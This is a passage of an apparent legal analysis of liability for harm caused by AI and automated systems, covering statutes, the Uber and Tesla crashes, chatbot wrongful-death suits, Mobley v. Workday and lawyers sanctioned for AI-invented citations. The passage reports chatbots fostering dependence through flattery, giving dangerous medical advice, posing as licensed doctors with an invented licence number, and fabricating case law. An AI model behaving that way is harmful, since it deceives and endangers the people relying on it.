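A claimant could try to use a code of ethics in the same way, even if the defendant had never agreed to it. In *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000), which followed a child's fall from playground equipment, a South Carolina court held that jurors could consider national safety guidelines that the school district had never adopted. Similarly, a company could not keep the ACM Code out of court just because none of its staff were ACM members.

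Several of Hurwitz and Lu's questions would cause difficulty, though. The Code addresses individual professionals, while the defendant would normally be a company. The Code does not define "extraordinary care", so an expert who told the jury that the scan company had failed to take it would have to explain the term, and would end up relying on something more specific, such as how competitors test their models. A judge might also worry that jurors would take a breach of "ethics" as proof of bad character.

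The Code would be more useful as evidence of what the industry knew. Since 2018 it has stated that the risks of machine learning systems need special attention, and that systems with unpredictable risks need frequent reassessment. A company that sold a model in 2024 and never checked it again could hardly argue that nobody had foreseen the problem. The Software Engineering Code's clause on approving software could similarly show that testing before release was an accepted duty by 1999.

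In Britain, courts may give more weight to guidance from professional bodies. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) mentions guidance on the use of AI from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, and expects such documents to frame how courts judge professionals in the fields they cover. But this guidance applies to surveyors who use AI, and the people who build it have no professional body with the same standing.

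### Statutes that give standards more force

A legislature can give compliance with a standard more weight than it would have at common law. Five laws do this in different ways.

| Law | What following a standard does | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024), Article 40 | Creates a presumption that the system meets the Act's matching requirements | Dealings with regulators |
| Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (2025) | Gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation and follows NIST's framework or a similar one | Lawsuits by the state's attorney general |
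| Colorado AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Gives a similar defence, and deployers must base a risk programme on NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar one | Lawsuits by the state's attorney general |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) | Gives no defence, but developers must publish whether and how they use standards | Public disclosure |
| Ohio Data Protection Act (2018) | Gives a defence to a business whose written security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework | Private lawsuits over data breaches |

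Only the Ohio law protects a company from lawsuits by people it has harmed, and it covers stolen data rather than faulty models. The Texas law took effect in January 2026, but a patient injured by the scan model could still sue for negligence, and the company's compliance would count only as ordinary evidence.

Article 40 depends on "harmonised standards", which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* notes that these do not yet exist for most of the Act's high-risk categories. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late. Hurwitz and Lu write that Article 40's presumption concerns compliance with the Act, and that each country's courts will decide what it means for an injury claim.

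The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It requires courts to presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. A breach of the AI Act could therefore help an injured patient, but meeting the Act's requirements would not protect the company from her claim.

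Colorado went furthest in writing reasonable care into a statute. Its 2024 Act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which would have covered the loan-scoring model if its refusals were discriminatory. Only the attorney general could enforce the duty. The legislature postponed the Act's start to June 2026, and according to Fryc a state working group then proposed a revision that removed every reference to outside standards. Companies that had built their programmes around NIST's framework to gain the Colorado defence could therefore lose it.

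Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would go further than Texas by protecting companies against product liability lawsuits. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system in line with industry best practice, and send the attorney general a data sheet describing the training data, the foreseeable risks and the results of tests by people who tried to make the system misbehave. This would serve the public better than a defence based on a framework alone, because an outsider could check the data sheet. But relying on "industry best practice" raises the same problem as in *The T.J. Hooper*, because a company could lag along with its whole industry and still have a defence.

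### The December 2026 audit commitments

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.

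A patient or a pedestrian cannot sue a company merely for breaking a promise it made to the White House. American law sometimes turns a voluntary promise into a duty, but Hurwitz and Lu explain that courts usually want proof that the claimant relied on the promise or that the promise increased the danger. In litigation over purely financial losses from genetically modified corn, a federal court in Kansas refused to find such a duty in the seed company Syngenta's alleged promise to follow an industry policy. Few people harmed by an AI system will have heard of an audit of it, so few could show that they relied on one.

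The promises are more likely to matter as evidence. If a company hires an auditor, ignores its own controls and releases a model that injures someone, the claimant can point out that the company broke its own rules. Courts treat internal rules as relevant but not decisive. False claims about audits in the company's advertising could support a separate case for misrepresentation. In *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023), a judge allowed evidence that a company had promoted its compliance with technical standards without testing for it.

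Audit reports could also supply the missing value for P, the probability of harm in the Hand formula. A company that has never measured how often its model gives dangerous advice can argue about P, but once an auditor reports a rate, the company must either fix the problem or explain why it did not. Lawyers may respond by asking auditors to write cautiously or to report by telephone. If judges allow companies to keep the reports confidential, claimants may never see them.

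The six companies could also create a custom by all hiring auditors. A competitor without an auditor would then have to explain its choice to a jury, as the tug owners had to explain the missing radios. The minimum standards could have a similar effect. Meeting them will not protect a company from liability, but a company that falls below them will find it hard to persuade a jury that it was careful.

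### The English statement on the supply chain

Most harm from AI will involve several companies, and American courts have not yet settled how far up the supply chain the duty of care extends. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement of 7 July 2026 gives a provisional answer for England and Wales. It does not bind judges, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects it to persuade them.

The Taskforce distinguishes the developer of an application, such as the scan model, from the developer of a "foundation model", a general-purpose model that other companies build on. An application developer may owe patients a duty if it knew or should have known that its model was likely to make errors, that radiologists would struggle to spot them, and that the errors would cause harm. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) notes that the drafters cite *Hollis v. Dow Corning* (1995),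 a Canadian case about a breast implant, to show how liability can be split between a doctor and the supplier of a medical product.

Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that, in most circumstances, foundation model developers are less likely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of their models. This seems fair when a hospital uses a general chatbot to read scans without telling anyone. It is harder to justify when thousands of people ask a chatbot medical questions, because the developer can see this use and so has less basis for calling it unforeseeable.

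The rule puts pressure on companies that build products on other companies' models. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls them the "squeezed middle", because an application developer may be liable to its product's users and have no right under its contract to recover the money from the model's supplier. A small company that builds a medical product on a large laboratory's model can rarely negotiate that contract.

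An NHS trust has a duty to its patients that it cannot delegate, so it could be liable for a fault in a supplier's diagnostic tool even if the trust itself took every reasonable step. The trust could then sue the supplier for a contribution. This works well for the patient, who needs to identify only the hospital.

The Taskforce also considers harm that no one in the chain intended:

- **Misuse by criminals.** A developer is usually not liable, just as a knife manufacturer is not liable for a stabbing. It might be if the system was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, though the Taskforce expects such cases to be rare.
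- **Autonomous acts.** The developer, the deployer or both are "highly likely" to be liable for what a system does by itself, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.
- **Missing records.** If a company did not keep the records that would show why its system acted as it did, a court may draw conclusions in the injured person's favour.

A&O Shearman doubts the comparison with knives, because one misused model could do far more damage than one knife. The rise in AI-assisted hacking during 2026 somewhat supports that doubt.

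Under the statement, a developer that sends out updates to fix safety problems is more likely to have taken on a duty to its users, so a cautious lawyer might advise against updates. A&O Shearman thinks other risks outweigh this one, because leaving a known fault unfixed makes an injury more likely and gives the claimant evidence of carelessness.

The statement does little to help people harmed by a system when no one is at fault. Britain's strict liability for defective products generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical object, such as a robot. Unless the law changes, a patient injured by the scan model would have to prove negligence or rely on the hospital's duty. The Law Commission is reviewing the rules and could recommend a change, which Parliament would have to adopt.

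### Negligence as the main rule for frontier developers

Choi argued for negligence liability in September 2024, saying that courts could already hear negligence claims against developers without a new statute. California's legislature had just passed a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it days later, and the law California passed in 2025 relies mainly on disclosure.

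His main reason is that negligence focuses on what the engineers and managers did, whereas regulators tend to look at how much computing power went into a model, and product liability depends on whether the model was defective. He also doubts the usual argument for strict liability, that it forces companies to use what they know to prevent harm. If developers do not know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost, they will pay the damages and the product will be no safer. Finally, he notes that courts have already moved much of product liability back towards reasonableness, which they regard as fairer.

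Developers could not escape a negligence claim by blaming the model. Choi rejects the argument that an unpredictable model is an independent actor that breaks the chain of causation, because a company that releases a volatile system without proper controls can foresee harm in general even if it cannot foresee the details. The English Taskforce takes a similar view of autonomous acts but leaves more room for the defence that nobody could have foreseen them.

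This is a good argument for allowing negligence claims, but a weaker one for relying on them alone. The claimant has to prove what a careful developer would have done, which is hard when only a few companies build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems), their practices change within months, and much of the evidence is inside the companies. An injured person would need expensive experts and access to internal documents before she could argue about B, P and L. As Hurwitz and Lu warn, early cases may also settle before any appeal court explains what reasonable care requires, so later claimants would have little precedent to rely on.

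Choi accepts that people who think AI is not ready for public release should prefer strict liability to negligence, and he recommended strict liability for the time being in *AI Malpractice*. The two rules are easier to reconcile if the choice between them depends on what developers know. Negligence works well for a known type of failure with an established test, such as a scan model's errors on older patients, because a jury can ask whether the company ran the test. Strict liability suits dangers that nobody can yet measure better, because a jury has little basis for judging the company's care, and a company that releases the model anyway is in a better position than its victims to pay for the harm.

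## How courts have divided blame for harm by automated systems

Few cases about machine learning have reached a verdict, so judges have had few chances to explain what a careful developer does. They have done more to settle whom an injured person can sue and who pays. The main cases so far concern a test car, a driver-assistance system, chatbots and hiring software.

| Case | Who faced the claim | Legal theory | Latest known result |
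|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, Tempe (2018 crash) | The safety driver | Negligent homicide, reduced to endangerment | Three years' probation in 2023 |
| Benavides v. Tesla | Tesla, after the driver had settled | Defective design and failure to warn | $243 million verdict in 2025, under appeal |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | The company, its two founders and Google | Product liability and negligence | Settlement in January 2026 |
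| Raine v. OpenAI | OpenAI companies and their chief executive | Product liability and negligence | Pending in San Francisco |
| Winters v. OpenAI | OpenAI companies and their chief executive | The same, plus breach of licensing laws | Pending in San Francisco |
| Mobley v. Workday | The software vendor | Employment discrimination | Older applicants allowed to join in 2025 |

### The Uber test car

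On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by a computer hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit at the wheel and take over if necessary, but she had a television programme streaming on her phone and kept looking down.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the sensors had picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, the system detected that a crash was imminent, but Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second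 pause before any hard braking, to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. They had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators, weak state oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there.

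Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company but did not give detailed reasons. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though she had little control over what the system did. The paper's main cases are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. At Three Mile Island, a light on the control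 panel led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. On the Air France flight, the autopilot disconnected when the speed sensors iced over, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. In both cases, much of the public discussion was about human error.

Nissenbaum worried that when many people contribute to a harm, no one is held responsible. Elish describes the opposite danger, that the person who happened to be nearest takes the blame for everyone involved.

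The Tempe crash only partly fits her description. Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and the police concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash, so she had more control than the Air France pilots. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails, so Uber should have supervised its operators more closely. The engineers who chose the one-second pause made a decision that mattered at least as much as hers, but no prosecutor charged them. Her case passes the test for assigning responsibility, since an identifiable person had a legal duty and was punished for neglecting it, but it did much less to divide the blame fairly.

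### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide blame by percentage. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

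McGee admitted fault and settled separately with Angulo and the Benavides family. The plaintiffs claimed that Tesla had designed and marketed Autopilot in a way that encouraged drivers to stop paying attention. According to Fortune (2025), their lawyers argued that even the name was misleading. Tesla replied that its technology had nothing to do with the crash and that McGee had overridden the system by keeping his foot on the accelerator.

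In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School. Under Florida law, each party generally pays only its own percentage of the damages. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* puts Tesla's payments at $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo.

| In millions of dollars | Benavides | Angulo | Total |
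|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | 59.0 | 70.0 | 129.0 |
| McGee's share (67%) | 39.5 | 46.9 | 86.4 |
| Tesla's share (33%) | 19.5 | 23.1 | 42.6 |
| Punitive damages, against Tesla only | | | 200.0 |
| Tesla's total | | | 242.6 |

The jury blamed McGee for two-thirds of the harm and Tesla for one-third, but Tesla owes far more money because the jury awarded punitive damages against it alone. These damages punish a defendant's conduct. Without them, the victims could have collected only a third of their compensation from Tesla and would have depended on McGee's settlement for the rest.

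The punitive award is the part of the verdict most at risk. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, and the two sides disagree about which compensatory figure to triple. Tripling the full $129 million gives a cap of $387 million, so the award would stand. Tripling only Tesla's share gives a cap of about $128 million, which would reduce the total Tesla owes to about $170 million.

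Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial. After the verdict, it filed a motion arguing that the verdict violated Florida law and common sense, and that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury (Electrek, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn the award or apply the three-to-one limit. They argued that excessive punishment discourages useful innovation (凤凰网, 2026). The appeal appears to be undecided.

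The verdict has probably made Tesla's other lawsuits more expensive to settle, but it does not bind other courts. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported another settlement in September. These settlements compensate families without resolving the legal question.

### What the automation levels prove

Arguments about blame in these car cases often depend on a technical standard called J3016. SAE International, a society of engineers, wrote it to sort driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, which includes Autopilot, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching but must take over when the car alerts them.

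Tesla's defence in Benavides relied on how Level 2 divides tasks between the driver and the system. The driver must always watch the road, so a driver who bends down to look for a phone has failed at his task, and the crash does not necessarily mean the system failed. The plaintiffs could use the same standard, J3016, against Tesla. It defines a system's "operational design domain" as the conditions in which its designers intend it to work. Tesla's manuals described Autopilot's steering feature as intended for controlled-access highways, yet the company let drivers switch it on elsewhere, including on the road where McGee crashed.

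J3016 cannot settle this dispute, because it describes its levels as technical descriptions, not legal categories or requirements. The label "Level 2" specifies what the driver was supposed to do, but not whether a careful company would have expected drivers to do it, or would have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads. An expert witness who uses the level to assign blame goes beyond the standard.

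The levels have a better-defined use in cases about advertising. Hurwitz and Lu discuss a class action by people who bought Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" feature. The parties argued over whether the company's statements implied a higher level than the cars had reached, and whether Tesla had sought permission from California to offer Level 3 features. The plaintiffs needed the standard only to describe what buyers could reasonably expect, and did not have to show that the cars were unsafe.

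### Garcia and Raine

Tesla could blame a driver, but the chatbot cases involve only a user and a program. The company's main defences in these cases are that the program is not a product and that the user misused it.

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14 in February 2024, after months of conversation with characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its co-founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had close business ties to the company. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her main claims proceed, including negligence and strict product liability.

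The company had argued that its chatbot was a service. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the judge treated it as a product for these claims because they concerned specific design features. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Google remained a defendant partly because it had allegedly supplied a component, which suggests that a court may consider claims against companies other than the one whose name is on the app.

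The distinction matters because strict liability covers defective products, whereas a company that provides a service is normally liable only if it was careless. The judge avoided classifying the whole app. A court can treat the lack of a reliable age check as a design choice, like a missing guard on a saw, but product liability fits less well when the complaint is about an idea that a character expressed. Courts have divided in a similar way over social media. One California judge dismissed a design claim because Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge examined each disputed feature of several platforms separately.

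The court decided only that Garcia's allegations, if true, could support a claim. Character.AI and Google settled with her and several other families in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the reasoning.

Adam Raine's parents brought the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in August 2025. Adam, who was 16, had died by suicide that April after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents alleged that the model's memory, flattery and tendency to prolong conversations had made him dependent on it, and that OpenAI had rushed the model to market without enough safety testing. OpenAI blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, noting that its terms required minors to have a parent's consent. It had previously acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

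Elish's idea applies uncomfortably here, because the nearest human is the person who died. A misuse defence is legitimate when someone uses a product in a way its maker could not anticipate, but it is much weaker when the maker knows that teenagers use the product for hours and that its safeguards weaken over time.

In February, the San Francisco Superior Court (2026) grouped Raine with eleven similar cases, a move OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The order also paused the cases until the courts had appointed a judge to manage them, which delayed the Raines more than families who had only just filed. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that by September OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over deaths and other harm to consumers, including 30 new suits over a school massacre in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

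By 1 December the group of San Francisco lawsuits against OpenAI had grown to 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The newest plaintiffs include the father of a 15-year-old in Lebanon, whom KQED interviewed for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. Judge Ethan Schulman has not yet decided whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a "software-based service" in its filings.

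Even if the families win that argument, they may struggle to prove a defect. In many states, a claimant must show that the maker could have adopted a safer design at reasonable cost. That may be harder to show for a language model than for a saw without a guard, because nobody can point to the part of the model that produced a particular sentence. The National Law Review article quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying that developers do not know at a precise level why a model makes the choices it does.

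The families' lawyers have tried to avoid this difficulty by attacking features that people at the company deliberately chose, such as persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms and prompts that invite another reply. This strategy is sensible because an engineer can switch such a feature off and compare the results, and company records should show who approved each feature and what the tests found. Causation would remain hard to prove, because a family must show that the death would not have happened with the feature off.

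### Winters and the licensing laws

Winters v. OpenAI, filed on 21 July 2026, is close to the kind of lawsuit Kaner had not yet seen, one over medical advice from software.

*AI in Health Care*, an analysis by the American law firm ArentFox Schiff, summarises the legal complaint of a pastor who began asking ChatGPT about his chronic health problems in June 2024. He alleges that the chatbot diagnosed him with a nervous system disorder, wrote him a recovery plan, and repeatedly told him that symptoms such as dizziness and tenderness in the groin were not serious. In July 2025 he nearly died when a blood clot reached his lungs. His doctors attributed the clot to long immobility, which he says resulted from following the chatbot's advice.

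Winters makes eight claims, several of them for ordinary product liability. Others rely on California's licensing laws, which allow only qualified people to practise medicine or psychology, and on a recent statute about AI in healthcare. He argues that OpenAI broke these laws and that the breach itself proves negligence, under the "negligence per se" rule that courts apply to traffic offences. He also wants the court to order OpenAI to stop offering the model or destroy it.

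If the argument works, Winters will not have to prove how a careful developer would have trained the model. That would help him, because the licensing laws, unlike NIST's framework, draw a clear line. But in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court refused to treat a chiropractor's lack of a medical licence as evidence of negligence, because the patient's injury came from poor treatment and not from the missing licence. The state's legislature later reversed that rule, but the reasoning could still persuade a judge elsewhere. The recent California statute may not help Winters either, since it took effect in January 2026, after his injury.

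Winters would also have to answer the claim that the user was at fault. ArentFox Schiff describes a randomised study by the Oxford Internet Institute with more than 1,200 participants. People who consulted chatbots about medical scenarios chose the right course of action less than half the time, but the chatbots diagnosed 94% of cases correctly when the researchers gave them the full details directly. OpenAI could cite this to show that users leave out important symptoms. Winters could reply that doctors are trained to ask about the symptoms patients leave out, and that the chatbots often did not ask.

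Others have sued on the same theory. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots had posed as licensed medical professionals and that one had invented a licence number. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. The invented licence number is the easiest case for a court, because patients rely on licences and the deception is plain. A chatbot that gives health information without posing as a doctor is more like a medical encyclopaedia, and courts have been reluctant to hold publishers of such books liable.

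### Mobley v. Workday

The plaintiff in Mobley v. Workday did not have to prove carelessness. Workday sells software that employers use to sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used it. They rejected him almost every time, once at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied.

Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued the software company Workday in 2023 rather than the employers that had rejected him. This was unusual because American laws against hiring discrimination mainly bind employers, and Workday was not the employer. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, dismissed his first complaint. In July 2024 she allowed a revised one to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. If Workday had taken over part of the employers' traditional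 job of choosing candidates, it could be liable too.

In Mobley v. Workday, the judge distinguished Workday's tools from a spreadsheet. An employer who filters a spreadsheet chooses the rule, and the spreadsheet only applies it. Mobley alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others using patterns it had learned. The judge added that distinguishing between software and human decision-makers could gut the discrimination laws.

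In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday had said in a filing that its software had been used to reject about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, so the group could be very large. Her ruling did not decide whether the tools discriminated.

The same reasoning would help with the loan-scoring model, where the bank and the software company could each say that the other should have compared refusals by age. Under an agency theory, both could be liable, even though the bank chose to buy the tool and the software company designed it. The theory applies only if a discrimination law covers the decision and the software company does more than supply a simple tool like a calculator.

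### Why the defendants are companies

Civil claimants have mostly not sued engineers. One reason is that employers are vicariously liable for harm their employees negligently cause at work, so suing the employee as well adds little to what claimants can recover. In California, employers must also generally reimburse employees for losses they incur in doing their jobs.

Under these legal theories, claimants also don't need to identify an individual. A claimant alleging a defective design has to prove a defect in the product, and Mobley's case depends on the results of a screening tool. Neither needs to know which engineer chose the training data. Negligence claims can focus on individuals, but an outsider rarely knows their names when filing suit. The Raine family tried to get around this by suing ten unnamed OpenAI employees, including engineers, whom they accused of helping to bypass safety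 testing.

When claimants do name individuals, they tend to name company leaders. Winters accuses Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of personal negligence in overseeing safety. American courts generally hold company officers liable only for wrongs they took part in, so Winters will need evidence of what Altman himself decided. Shazeer and De Freitas are engineers as well as founders of Character.AI, but Garcia sued them as the people who built and led the company.

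Criminal law differs because a prosecutor usually must prove a particular person's guilty act and state of mind. Those are easier to prove against a driver who was using a phone, or Volkswagen engineers who discussed a fraud in a meeting, than against a team that gradually settled on a one-second pause.

Software development's lack of recognised professional status also affects who can be sued. A patient can sue a surgeon by name because surgeons personally owe their patients a professional duty. Courts have rarely recognised such a duty for software developers.

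Law firms, scholars and journalists have written extensively about these cases without mentioning a pleading or judgment that cites the ACM Code or another computing society's code. One of the many complaints may cite such a code, but the citation has not been important enough to attract notice. Claimants have instead used the companies' own words. Winters cites OpenAI's safety report on the model, which acknowledged the risk that users would become too emotionally reliant on it. The plaintiffs in Benavides relied on Musk's statements and the name "Autopilot".

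On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had falsely claimed its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the complaints mention an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research and the age rating OpenAI gave its app. Iowa added a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. A company's promise to the public can be more useful in court than a profession's code, because the defendant made it and customers may have relied on it.

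### Product liability for software in Europe

The European Union has settled by legislation the question that Judge Schulman still has to decide. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI systems, as a product whether the company sells a copy or provides access online. It treats the developer as the manufacturer. Free open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity.

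An injured person must prove that a defect in the product caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, if she shows that they are likely. Courts can also order the company to disclose evidence. The manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates under its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Judges must also take into account a product's ability to keep learning.

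Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink because a third party, such as a careless driver, also contributed to the harm. If the directive had applied in Benavides and a court had found Autopilot defective, Tesla would have owed the whole $129 million in compensation instead of 33% of it, and would have had to recover McGee's share from him. The victims would have borne less of the risk that a responsible party could not pay. But European courts rarely award punitive damages, so Tesla would probably have owed less in total.

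Families in the Raines' position would also find some parts of a claim easier to make, since the directive covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as death and physical injury. But its preamble excludes information as such from the definition of a product, so a chatbot company could argue that its program is a product but the answer that caused the harm is only information. This argument should be weaker against claims about memory, age checks and other features than against claims about a single answer.

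The directive does not cover financial loss or discrimination, so it would not help Mobley or a person refused a loan by a scoring model. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with claims like theirs. A claimant who proved that a company had breached a duty of care could have asked the court to presume that the breach caused the AI system's output. Claimants could also have sought records about high-risk systems. The proposal would not have created strict liability.

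The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Supporters of the withdrawal argued that the revised product rules and the AI Act were enough and that companies needed fewer overlapping laws. Their argument is reasonable for physical injuries, which the product rules now cover well, but weak for someone refused a loan. She must rely on discrimination and data protection law, or else prove under national law that someone was careless and that the carelessness led to the refusal.

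## Lawyers and doctors who rely on machine learning

Clients and patients start from a stronger position than the people suing OpenAI or Workday, because nobody disputes that lawyers and doctors owe them a duty of care. Both professions have licences, written codes, customary standards of care and regulators that can bar members from practising. The existing rules still apply when a lawyer or doctor relies on incorrect output from a machine learning system, and courts have already applied them to lawyers in such cases hundreds of times.

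### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York over an injury on a flight, and his lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls this the first high-profile example of a lawyer citing invented cases in a brief. On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. He found that the two lawyers responsible had acted in bad faith by consciously avoiding learning the truth and making misleading statements to the court.

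One of the invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly came from a federal appeals court in 2018. Castel attached its text to his ruling and marked it as a fake that nobody should cite. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, at first published the text with working links, some of which led to other fake cases. Within days they replaced the text with an image.

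### How a signature assigns responsibility

Judge Castel could apply Rule 11 of the federal rules for civil lawsuits without knowing why ChatGPT invents cases. The rule requires a lawyer to sign every document she files. Her signature certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her position. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes Castel's reasoning that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" A judge can fine a lawyer who breaks the rule, make her pay the other side's costs or strike out her brief. The judge can also report her to the body that disciplines lawyers in her state, which can suspend or disbar her.

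This meets the test for assigning responsibility because the signature identifies a person, the rule gives her a duty, and the judge can punish her for neglecting it. The rule is also easy to enforce because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up the cases cited against their clients.

The duty does not depend on the tool. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court addressed a criminal appeal brief that cited two nonexistent cases. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), the lawyer denied using generative AI to write the passage and could not explain how the citations got there. The court referred her to its disciplinary counsel without deciding where they came from. By contrast, an investigator examining the loan-scoring model would have to trace the error to its source before blaming anyone.

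Courts can also apply the rules to several lawyers working on one document. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach over one brief but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

### The number of cases and the penalties

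In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began recording decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. His database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). It covers many countries, and many entries record only a warning.

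Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October, when it held 1,492 American cases. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. The database lists a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases and a sum of money in 158. The median sum was $3,000, and the larger sums include the other side's legal fees.

| Case | Penalty | What the lawyer had done after the error |
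|---|---|---|
| People v. Crabill (Colorado, 2023) | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served | Kept quiet about it before a hearing, then falsely blamed an intern |
| Couvrette v. Wisnovsky (Oregon, 2025–26) | $110,204 | The fake cases disappeared from the brief, but the statements of law they had supported stayed |
| Fletcher v. Experian (federal appeals court, 2026) | $2,500 | Was not forthcoming with the court |
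| Lnu v. Blanche (federal appeals court, 2026) | $2,500 each, and six months' suspension from that court | Two lawyers corrected the filing without disclosing the use of AI |

In Fletcher and Lnu, the judges wrote that a lawyer who had been open about the error would probably, or might, have received a lighter penalty. This gives lawyers a good reason to admit errors, one that the computing societies' procedures do not give engineers.

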